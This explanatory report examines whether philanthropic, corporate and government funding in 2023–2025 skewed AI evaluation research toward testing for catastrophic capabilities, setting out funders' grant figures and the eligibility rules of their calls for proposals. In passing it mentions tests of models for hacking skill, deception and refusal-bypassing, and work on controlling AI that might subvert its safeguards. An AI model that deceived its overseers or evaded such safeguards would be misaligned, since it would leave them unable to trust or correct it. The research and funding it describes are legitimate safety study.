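# Whether Evaluation Funding Skewed AI Research Toward Catastrophic-Capability Testing

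## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. Large models acquire their abilities through training on text and other data, so developers test them to find out what they have learned. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Others are single studies, such as an experiment in which novices attempt a laboratory task with and without a model's help.

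Researchers call a test a first-party evaluation when the model's developer runs it and a third-party evaluation when anyone else does, such as a university, nonprofit or government institute. Developers report many of their results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Several also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

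Between 2023 and 2025, philanthropies worried about human extinction, AI companies and new government institutes all funded tests for catastrophic capabilities in AI. Critics say the money pulled evaluation research toward biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and away from fairness, social harm and everyday accuracy.

### Three kinds of test

Catastrophic-capability testing examines whether a model could help cause mass harm, mainly through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, or autonomous action and AI research. Cybench, which Stanford researchers released in 2024, is a cyber example. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. The model runs commands on a computer, reads the output and tries again, and it solves a task by submitting the right flag.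 A high score is evidence that the model can find and exploit weaknesses, but it is little evidence of how the model would fare against a defended network or whether anyone would use it to attack one.

Social-impact evaluation covers bias, unequal performance, privacy, harmful content, environmental cost and similar effects on people. The best-known bias test is probably BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which researchers at New York University built in 2021. Each item describes two people from different social groups and asks a question about them. In one version, the text gives too little information to answer. For example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. In the other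 version, an added sentence supplies the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype, and the scorers check whether the model still gets it right. Other work in this category looks at one use of AI in detail. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), for example, examines AI hiring and proposes a "Risk Report Card" for explaining the results to people outside research.

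Reliability evaluation examines whether a model is accurate and consistent in ordinary use. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that is not seriously disputed. A grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category matters because a model that declines to answer when it does not know is safer to rely on than one that guesses, even if both get the same number right.

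These kinds of evaluation are harder to separate than the examples suggest. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that safety evaluation can mean testing for hate speech or for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, and it traces both outputs to the text on which developers trained the model. A single test of whether users can talk a model out of its refusals may include both sorts of request, so anyone who counts evaluations by type has to decide how to classify it.

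### The funders

The largest philanthropic funder in the dispute is Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. One half of the organisation works on global catastrophic risks, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its staff. The Long-Term Future Fund is a smaller grantmaker within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. Part of the movement gives high priority to preventing human extinction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, has a programme on the science of AI safety.

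Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. The Forum and philanthropic partners set up a fund for outside safety research. Developers also pay to test their own models. The UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models and gives grants. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and also tests models.

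Funding for the social side of AI has come from other sources and in smaller amounts. *Closing the Gap*, by the newsletter writer bradleclerc, describes ethics funding as scattered across universities, public agencies and progressive foundations until October 2025, when ten foundations formed a coalition called Humanity AI.

Many of these funders award grants through public calls for proposals, which set rules on what is eligible. The philanthropic and corporate categories overlap more than their names suggest. The technology news site TNW points out that money for AI safety may arrive as founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets, but it comes from the same handful of AI companies.

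### What the critics say

Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, made an early version of the complaint. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she wrote that effective altruism was "driving the research agenda" in AI. In March 2023, Margaret Mitchell, her former co-lead, similarly criticised an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit to which the Musk Foundation is a major donor, had organised the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter asserted priorities and "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI".

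In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put public money into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson warned that research priorities were being set around a technical agenda too narrow for the problem. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.

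In 2024 a special issue of the journal *First Monday* developed the criticism. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied the people around effective altruism and AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They described four practices that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They also argued that grants from the FTX Future Fund strengthened the community's influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund, which was tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, spread capital through the community in 2022 before the exchange collapsed. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, made a broader claim, quoted by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that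 what computer scientists can publish appears "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists".

Most of this criticism concerns AI research or AI policy as a whole. It covers evaluation as one part of the agenda, if at all. Gebru's main worry in 2022 was that the money sped up a race to build harmful systems, and Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, criticize the drive to create artificial general intelligence. The claim that funding skewed evaluation research is narrower than these broader claims, and either could be true even if the other were false.

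The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most explicit account of how a skew could arise. They distinguish two conceptions of AI safety. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias and privacy counts as much as work on bioterrorism. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They argue that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but that in practice the field often follows the Catastrophic one. Their evidence includes an influential 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that defined machine-learning safety "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

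The choice of definition affects funding, because a field's boundary helps determine who counts as an expert and which projects funders will consider. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent with one that ranks them by how much catastrophic harm they would prevent. The second community passes over work on present harms without weighing its merits. They add that two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that already believes in the catastrophic agenda would present its result as a lesson about future systems. The other team would appear to be outside the field.

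An obvious objection is that the broader definition would leave work on catastrophes short of money. They reply that such work would still be funded wherever it deserved to be, and would lose only its automatic priority. They suspect it would not rank above other work on its merits, though they do not try to show this. They ask funders to accept proposals that do not mention catastrophe. Their argument is conceptual. They describe a mechanism and give examples of the definition in use, but do not measure how much money it moved.

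### Who disputes it

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, first posted in December 2023, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the complaint "resource imbalance" and set out both sides of it. The researchers they label Ethics hold that existential risk draws money and talent away from pressing social harms. These researchers also see the other camp, Alignment, as better coordinated and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Some in Alignment deny that the imbalance exists. For this denial, Bristow and colleagues cite a September 2023 essay in which Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, treats the charge that one cause distracts from another as a thinly disguised fight over group status.

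Bristow and colleagues stress that both camps are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. They trace much of the quarrel to a prior disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, since spending on that risk seems proportionate to people who think it likely and wasteful to people who think it negligible. People also disagree about whether a dollar for one cause is a dollar lost to the other. Bristow and colleagues advise testing such claims empirically, and they list two early attempts to find out whether the camps compete.

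Others object to choosing between catastrophic risks and present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that concern about extinction is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Some critics make the opposite complaint, that social issues have been gaining ground at the expense of catastrophic risks. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, from March 2024, the venture capital executive Mike Solana called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to group diversity in generated images with threats to civilisation. These arguments, like the statement to the US Senate in which Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society urged lawmakers to put present harms first, are mostly about attention and do not show where research money went.

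### Three statements inside one claim

People who say that funding skewed evaluation research may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Statement | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth: catastrophic-capability testing became a larger share of evaluation research | Its fraction of new benchmarks, papers or system-card tests rises over the years under one consistent sorting rule | The fraction stays level, even though the number of such tests climbs |
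| Cause: funding produced that growth | Growth follows the grants and is strongest among the researchers who received them | Growth began before the money, or researchers without grants took up the same tests just as fast |
| Displacement: other work lost resources as a result | A funder, team or researcher drops fairness or reliability work in order to take up catastrophic-capability testing | Fairness and reliability work keeps its people and money, or loses them for an unrelated reason |

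Growth is the easiest to check, but the answer depends on what one counts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), for example, analysed 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences. The safety papers come from an earlier review, to which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 laboratories and from individual authors. The near-equal totals result from how they collected the papers and don't measure the relative size of the fields.

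Their results are also a reason not to use "AI safety" as a stand-in for catastrophic-capability testing. The safety papers most often discussed the risks of badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and flawed benchmarks. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared less often. Both communities study evaluation, but ethics researchers focus mostly on fairness, while safety researchers focus on weak performance, robustness, misuse and loss of control. Money for "safety" could therefore pay for reliability testing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about framing raises another problem. If funders reward talk of catastrophe, researchers may relabel work they would have done anyway, and a count based on titles and abstracts would record a shift in research that had not happened.

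Causation is harder to establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a competition for scarce resources, including funding, and say that private funding and lobbying may be among its main drivers, but they did not study that question. The most direct evidence is a paper's list of funders. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), for example, credits both the Long-Term Future Fund and DARPA, the US military's research agency. This shows that existential-risk money reached research on evaluation, but not what the author would have written with only the DARPA grant or with neither. A stronger test would compare the later work of applicants who narrowly won a grant with that of applicants who narrowly missed one.

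Timing is weaker evidence of funders' influence than one might hope. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data-based history on the forum LessWrong, finds that funding and research attention rarely rise at the same time. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, received about 37 times the attention its grants would predict, while in governance the funding came before the publications. Where research comes first, funders may be following researchers. Funders and their allies can also influence research without grants. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker credits dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years with concrete progress on worst-case risks, arguably including government safety institutes and companies' safety frameworks. If that is right, counting funded papers would miss an important way the community shaped testing. Funding also isn't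 needed to explain all the growth in testing, since researchers have more reason to test for hacking as models get better at it.

Most critics care about displacement, but a fall in other research's share of evaluations cannot establish it. Suppose researchers publish 100 evaluations in one year, 10 of them on catastrophic capabilities, and 200 a few years later, 60 of them on catastrophic capabilities. Other evaluations have fallen from 90 percent of the total to 70 percent, but their number has grown from 90 to 140. New money has funded additional work, and researchers who study bias may have lost no grants.

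The same figures do not rule out displacement either. Perhaps the other kinds would have reached 170 if some of the people who would have built them had not been hired on catastrophe grants. Showing displacement requires a comparison with what would have happened without those grants, which publication counts cannot provide. More direct evidence would be a foundation closing one programme to open another, a company moving staff between teams, or a researcher explaining a change of topic.

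Even then, the cause may not be displacement. The companies in Lazar and Nelson's example cut one kind of team while investing in another. Displacement would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if the companies were cutting costs and would have closed those teams anyway. A small share may also have older causes. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that philanthropic grants on AI's social effects have gone largely to policy research, advocacy, journalism and community work. It found no funder among those it examined that makes independent evaluation of deployed systems a condition of its grants. Some fairness testing may be missing because the foundations most sympathetic to it were paying for other things.

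## How much money went into evaluation research and who gave it

Between 2023 and 2025, identifiable funders committed roughly $290 million to AI evaluation or to public bodies that do it. Government institutes account for about $200 million of that, though they spend part of their budgets on other things. Foundations and AI companies supplied the other $86 million, approximately, and more than half of it was for tests of dangerous capabilities. AI companies do not publish what they spend on testing their own models.

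The total is approximate because funders announce different kinds of figures. A pledge is a promise to give money later, a budget is what an organisation may spend on all its work over some period, and a grant commits money to a named recipient, often in instalments. A five-year budget and a one-year grant can look alike in a list, even though the grant may run out before the organisation has spent a quarter of its budget.

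### Open Philanthropy

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. An agent combines a large language model with software that lets it work through open-ended tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or running commands. Open Philanthropy expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years, and it closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. The grants funded Cybench and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, among other projects. The British and American institutes have since used both to test new models before release.

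Only part of the $25 million for evaluations went to the catastrophic-capability tests that concern critics. Applicants could also propose tests of whether agents can do the work of human professionals, and Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the text of a second call, acknowledges that the earlier call did not focus solely on catastrophic capabilities.

The second call, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, opened in February 2025 and closed on 1 April. It covered harder benchmarks for catastrophic risks, better methods of evaluation, and ways to give outside testers access to models. Grants ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, but that range does not give a total. A separate call at about the same time, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, had an expected total of roughly $40 million over five months, but for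 a wider list of research into understanding and controlling AI.

Agent benchmarks made up about half of Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety research in 2024, and about 15 percent of a broader total that includes security work and field-building (training and supporting people to enter the field). Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports roughly $25 million spent on agent benchmarks and roughly $50 million committed to technical safety research overall. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the broader total at $168 million.

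An outside count in October 2024 put the share higher, at 68 percent. For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, Barnes (2024) downloaded Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, kept those filed under risks from advanced AI, removed the policy grants and sorted the rest by topic, usually from the grant's name alone. Barnes warned that the sorting contained errors. The count found $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024 up to that point, of which about $19 million went to evaluation and benchmarking, most of it connected with the agent-benchmark call.

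Barnes also found that other technical safety grants had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83 percent below the 2022 figure. Barnes worried that Open Philanthropy was paying to find out when AI becomes dangerous but doing too little to make it safe, so that good tests might neither stop anyone from building a dangerous system nor prompt action once someone had. This concern was unrelated to fairness research.

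An Open Philanthropy staff member who made technical safety grants agreed with most of this, including that much of the past year's grantmaking had gone to evaluations solicited through the call, but raised two objections. First, they said the $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years, because two months of 2024 remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. Second, they argued that evaluations could lead to action, since seeing what models can do and how fast they are improving might persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

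The year-end figures support the objection about timing more strongly than "modest" implied. If Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical safety in 2024 and half of it went to benchmarks, about $25 million went to everything else. That is 60 percent below Barnes's figure for 2022, whereas Barnes projected a drop of 83 percent. The comparison is loose because Open Philanthropy and Barnes may have defined technical safety differently. The public database also generally omits grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to other donors, who supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024.

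Even on Barnes's numbers, evaluation cannot account for the whole decline in other safety grants. Of the $51.3 million fall, $18.7 million came between 2022 and 2023, and the agent-benchmark call opened only in the last weeks of 2023. Open Philanthropy now thinks it spent too slowly on technical safety, and it gave other reasons for the slow pace: trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the returns on its earlier grants.

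### Outside evaluators and the companies' fund

The largest private commitment in these years came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED, rather than from Open Philanthropy. In October 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a project that develops and runs tests to monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million was for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. METR's partner is RAND, an American policy research institute whose AI evaluations mainly cover how people might misuse the technology.

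The Audacious Project's backers include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, which give most of their money to causes such as health and poverty. METR did not say which backers paid for Canary. The grant weakens the claim that a few donors worried about extinction paid for the tests, but does not refute it, because evaluators who shared that worry developed the idea before the donors backed it.

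METR describes the Audacious money as its first funding on an institutional scale. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK institute and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also recommended grants to it. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It also has a personal connection to Open Philanthropy through Ajeya Cotra, who led the agent-benchmark call there and now works on METR's technical staff.

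Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, depended more directly on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* lists another $2,178,700 in May 2024, for a total of about $3.7 million. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and it pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Apollo also studies AI governance and the inner workings of models, so not all of the money paid for tests.

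Epoch AI's funding is harder to classify. The nonprofit is best known for data on trends in AI, but it also builds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Open Philanthropy that total about $19.8 million between 2023 and 2025. Only $70,000 of that is listed for a named benchmark, to improve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Counting all of the grants as evaluation money would raise the private total of $86 million by almost a quarter. That total counts none of them, so it leaves out some real evaluation work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says it secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. These are also hard to classify because they are for its research and field-building as a whole (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

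AI companies contributed through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the donors as its four founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the launch announcement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the fund's main purpose was to support new evaluations and methods of deliberately provoking models to misbehave, both aimed at potentially dangerous capabilities.

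By the end of 2025 the fund had awarded about $9.2 million in two rounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of the December 2025 round, worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, about seven of the projects are evaluations, including SecureBio's tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Others are closer to defence, such as the California Institute of Technology's use of AI to detect biological threats disguised as ordinary proteins.

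Schmidt Sciences spread its money more widely. In February 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models, so that they would be "less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused". This aim included reliability as well as harm and misuse. The recipients ranged from Yoshua Bengio, who has warned publicly about catastrophic risks, to Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a critic of inflated claims about AI. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) also mentions computing support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models, which a count in dollars leaves out. A count of grants is also incomplete if it excludes the companies' own schemes, such as Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, which pays other organisations to build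 tests.

### Government institutes

The data-based history of AI safety published on LessWrong lists the budgets of public bodies and converts them into dollars. Britain gave its taskforce on advanced models £100 million (about $125 million) in 2023, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The American institute received $10 million in 2024. Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute, and Australia budgeted A$29.9 million over four. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, set aside €9.08 million.

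Several of these sums had barely begun to be paid out by the end of 2025. Spread evenly, Canada's budget comes to about $7.3 million a year and Australia's to about $4.9 million. The British figure is closer to money already spent, since the institute's budget has been about £50 million a year.

Not all of this money is for evaluation, either. The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, a different activity from testing them. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million and 60 grants, according to UK AISI. Canada's institute backed it from the start and Australia's joined later, so those two budgets also pay for some alignment research. Companies and foundations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, also contributed, so the £27 million is not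 all public money. Institutes also employ policy staff, write guidance and build software for others to use.

METR receives support from the UK institute and has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Adding METR's income to the institutes' budgets would therefore count some of the money twice.

| Giver | Date | Amount | Kind of figure | What it was for |
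|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, agent-benchmark call | November 2023 to July 2024 | $25 million | Grants made | Benchmarks for AI agents |
| Open Philanthropy, capability-evaluation call | February to April 2025 | $200,000 to $5 million per project | Range for one grant, not a total | Harder benchmarks, better methods, outside access to models |
| Open Philanthropy, to Apollo Research | June 2023 and May 2024 | $3.7 million | Grants made | Running costs of an evaluator |
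| Audacious Project, to METR and RAND | October 2024 | About $38 million | Commitment | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| AI Safety Fund (AI companies and foundations) | October 2023 to December 2025 | Over $10 million | Pledge, of which $9.2 million granted | Mostly tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Schmidt Sciences | February 2025 | $10 million | Grants awarded | Methods for testing language models |
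| United Kingdom | 2023 | £100 million ($125 million) | Founding budget | Everything the institute does |
| United States | 2024 | $10 million | Budget | Everything the institute does |
| Canada | 2024 | C$50 million ($36.5 million) | Five-year budget | Everything the institute does |
| Australia | 2025 | A$29.9 million ($19.7 million) | Four-year budget | Everything the institute does |
| EU AI Office | 2025 | €9.08 million ($9.8 million) | Budget for contracts | Technical help from outside experts |

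### Which givers mattered most

The LessWrong history puts evaluation funding at $96.7 million, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. That is about 13 percent of the $763.6 million in AI safety grants and budgets it itemises. Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU account for $76 million, or 79 percent, of the evaluation funding. Schmidt Sciences supplied $10 million, the AI Safety Fund $9.2 million and Open Philanthropy $1.5 million. On these figures, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund together provided 11 percent, which would make it hard to argue that existential-risk philanthropy and AI companies paid for the growth in testing.

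But $1.5 million is far too low for Open Philanthropy. It matches the start-up grant to Apollo Research and leaves out the agent-benchmark call. The author itemised only some of Open Philanthropy's individual grants and relied mainly on its annual totals for technical safety, which are not divided by topic. The evaluation column therefore omits most of Open Philanthropy's evaluation money. It also includes nothing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR.

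Correcting the entry from $1.5 million to $25 million raises the total to $120.2 million. The two funders gave $34.2 million of that, or 28 percent. Their share is 29 percent if the Apollo grant is also kept.

The total also omits the largest public body, because the history classifies the UK institute's founding money as field-building. Adding that £100 million brings the total to about $245 million and lowers the two givers' share to 14 percent. The same dataset can therefore give a share of 11, 14 or 28 percent, depending on which omissions one corrects.

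Canary is missing too. With it and Apollo's second grant included, foundations and companies supplied about $86 million of $287 million, or 30 percent. That calculation counts the government budgets entirely as evaluation money. The private share would be 46 percent if half of those budgets went to evaluation, and 63 percent if a quarter did. None of the budgets in the table separates testing from other spending, so the figures are not enough to determine whether governments or private donors paid for most of the evaluation in these years.

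Private funding may have had more influence than public funding on which benchmarks researchers built, even though the amount was smaller. Private grants reached evaluators in 2023 and 2024, when most of the public institutes were new or did not yet exist. The terms of a private funding call also determine what an academic laboratory can propose, while an institute's budget pays for whatever its government and staff decide to test.

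### Growth in 2026

Private funding for AI safety has since grown far faster than anything in the table. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments for technical safety, security and field-building to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A funding call the size of the 2023 call would be about 2.5 percent of the expected 2026 total.

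The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates funding across the whole field at about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals cover only the funders it lists, and many of the underlying figures are the compiler's guesses from public information. Some grants appear twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, which is more than 70 percent of that year's total and a little above the organisation's own figure. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in this area in 2025 and is listed at $250 million for 2026.

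Neither source lists evaluation funding separately, but the largest recent grants suggest that most of the new money is going elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems even if they try to subvert their safeguards. Epoch AI is the closest to an evaluator among the recipients of these large grants, with $68 million over three years for benchmarks, data and economic research.

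Evaluators are asking for smaller sums. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, only one of which was measuring capabilities. The others were risk assessment and ways to monitor AI agents. Apollo Research has begun to look beyond grants. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and mentioned fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026).

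### Money for fairness and public-interest AI

Foundations concerned with AI's effects on society announced more money than private funders of evaluation did. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Open Society and Packard, had pledged more than $200 million. That is eight times Open Philanthropy's agent-benchmark call and more than twice the private total for evaluation from 2023 to 2025.

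The pledge covered protecting democracy and rights, developing AI in the public interest, helping workers adapt, improving transparency and accountability, and supporting international rules. Evaluation fits best under transparency and accountability, but the foundations did not earmark an amount for it. To match the $25 million, they would have had to spend about an eighth of the pledge on testing AI systems. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* found that grants in this area have mostly paid for work other than testing, so the actual share was probably smaller.

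Humanity AI, the coalition of foundations formed in October 2025, is bigger still. It pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year if spent evenly, across five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. It again gives no separate amount for evaluation. Because the coalition formed so late, hardly any of its money could have paid for a fairness benchmark before 2026, so including the $500 million in a comparison for 2023 to 2025 would make the social side look much richer than it was.

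The clearest example of money for technical fairness research dates from 2019, when the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to put up to $10 million each over three years into a programme called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. The programme covered methods for reducing bias and explaining a system's decisions as well as measuring bias, so only part of the money was for social-impact evaluation. It made its awards before 2023, so it was not funding new projects when the calls for catastrophic-capability tests began.

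That same year, the Foundation partnered with Open Philanthropy to launch Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that funded research on the safety of systems that learn from data. It was nearly the same size as the fairness programme, but the Foundation's partner this time was a philanthropy worried about catastrophe rather than a company under pressure over biased products. The LessWrong history covers only AI safety, so its funding total includes the safety programme but not the fairness one.

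Some funders also support work on both social harms and dangerous capabilities. The Packard Foundation, for example, joined two public-interest coalitions, the 2023 pledge and Humanity AI, and also gave to the AI Safety Fund and METR. But METR and the fund exist largely to run or pay for tests of models, while neither coalition set aside an amount for evaluation.

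## How funders' calls for proposals decided what was eligible

Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call for agent benchmarks ruled out any project that measured fairness. This is strong written evidence for the critics, but it is limited because the same list ruled out work on alignment, a central worry of people who fear catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also used the call to fund tests of accounting, legal work and software engineering. The call that followed in 2025 was much narrower.

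### The 2023 call

When Open Philanthropy wrote the call, some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the question. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, people who feared a catastrophe from AI and people who doubted it made the same forecasts about benchmark scores but still disagreed about the danger, so evidently neither side thought the scores were decisive.

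Most benchmarks of the time asked self-contained questions. The few built for agents put them in video games or gave them small errands on the web, and even a perfect score on the errands would not reveal how close an agent was to doing a professional's job. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that could help predict whether and when agents would be able to do any of these things:

- replace or outperform people in professions that employ a large share of workers
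- steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people, spread destructive technologies such as bioweapons, or cause other damage on that scale
- greatly speed up technological research, especially research on AI itself.

The slides for Open Philanthropy's webinar on its request for proposals (RFP), *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, give several reasons to test agents in particular. Among them are that autonomous pursuit of goals "underlies most stories about AIs causing catastrophes" and that few evaluations covered it. But the slides also suggest benchmarks in medicine, up to diagnoses that take several days, and in mathematics, up to results good enough for a journal.

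Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly on three qualities, which it called the "three Cs". One was construct validity, a term from psychology for how closely a measurement tracks what researchers want to measure. A well-being questionnaire has poor construct validity if unhappy people tick "satisfied" out of politeness. For agents, Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions. It held games to a higher standard, because sceptics and believers would draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

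The hardest tasks also had to be consequential. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had proposed asking an AI to make a million dollars. Open Philanthropy accepted less demanding tasks, ones that would take an expert in a common and well-paid profession at least a few hours. The last quality was a continuous scale. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from below 10 percent to above 50 percent, and such jumps make a benchmark a poor warning signal. Designers could smooth the rise by giving partial credit or adding easier versions of the hard tasks.

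In exchange, Open Philanthropy would accept benchmarks that cost thousands of dollars to run, relied on human judges, gave different results on different runs or contained only ten or twenty tasks. It pointed applicants to METR's tasks and software for help. It also disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began.

Six kinds of project were ineligible:

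| Ineligible work | Open Philanthropy's examples |
|---|---|
| Better designs for agents, tried out on existing benchmarks | ReAct, Toolformer |
| Benchmarks for a model that only writes answers and uses no tools | MMLU, LegalBench |
| Tests of whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try to trick it | HarmBench |
| Measures of alignment, values, ethics or fairness | ETHICS, BiasBench, StereoSet |
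| Tools that put models to beneficial use | Help for doctors, therapists or speakers of minority languages |
| Broader studies or forecasts of real-world impact | Randomised trials, surveys of experts |

Some of these exclusions follow from the format, since a multiple-choice exam is not an agent benchmark. The exclusion of fairness goes further, because Open Philanthropy applied it even to projects that studied agents. A researcher who wanted to test whether an AI recruiter treats applicants of different races alike would have been ineligible, even though the project had an agent, a realistic profession and a consequential task.

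Open Philanthropy's call excluded tests of fairness, alignment and refusal because they measure how a model tends to behave, whereas the funder wanted to know how competently an agent performs a task when it doesn't refuse. That distinction is reasonable, and it worked against the funder's allies as well as its critics. The webinar slides also rule out demonstrations of misaligned models, which are a staple of research on catastrophic risk.

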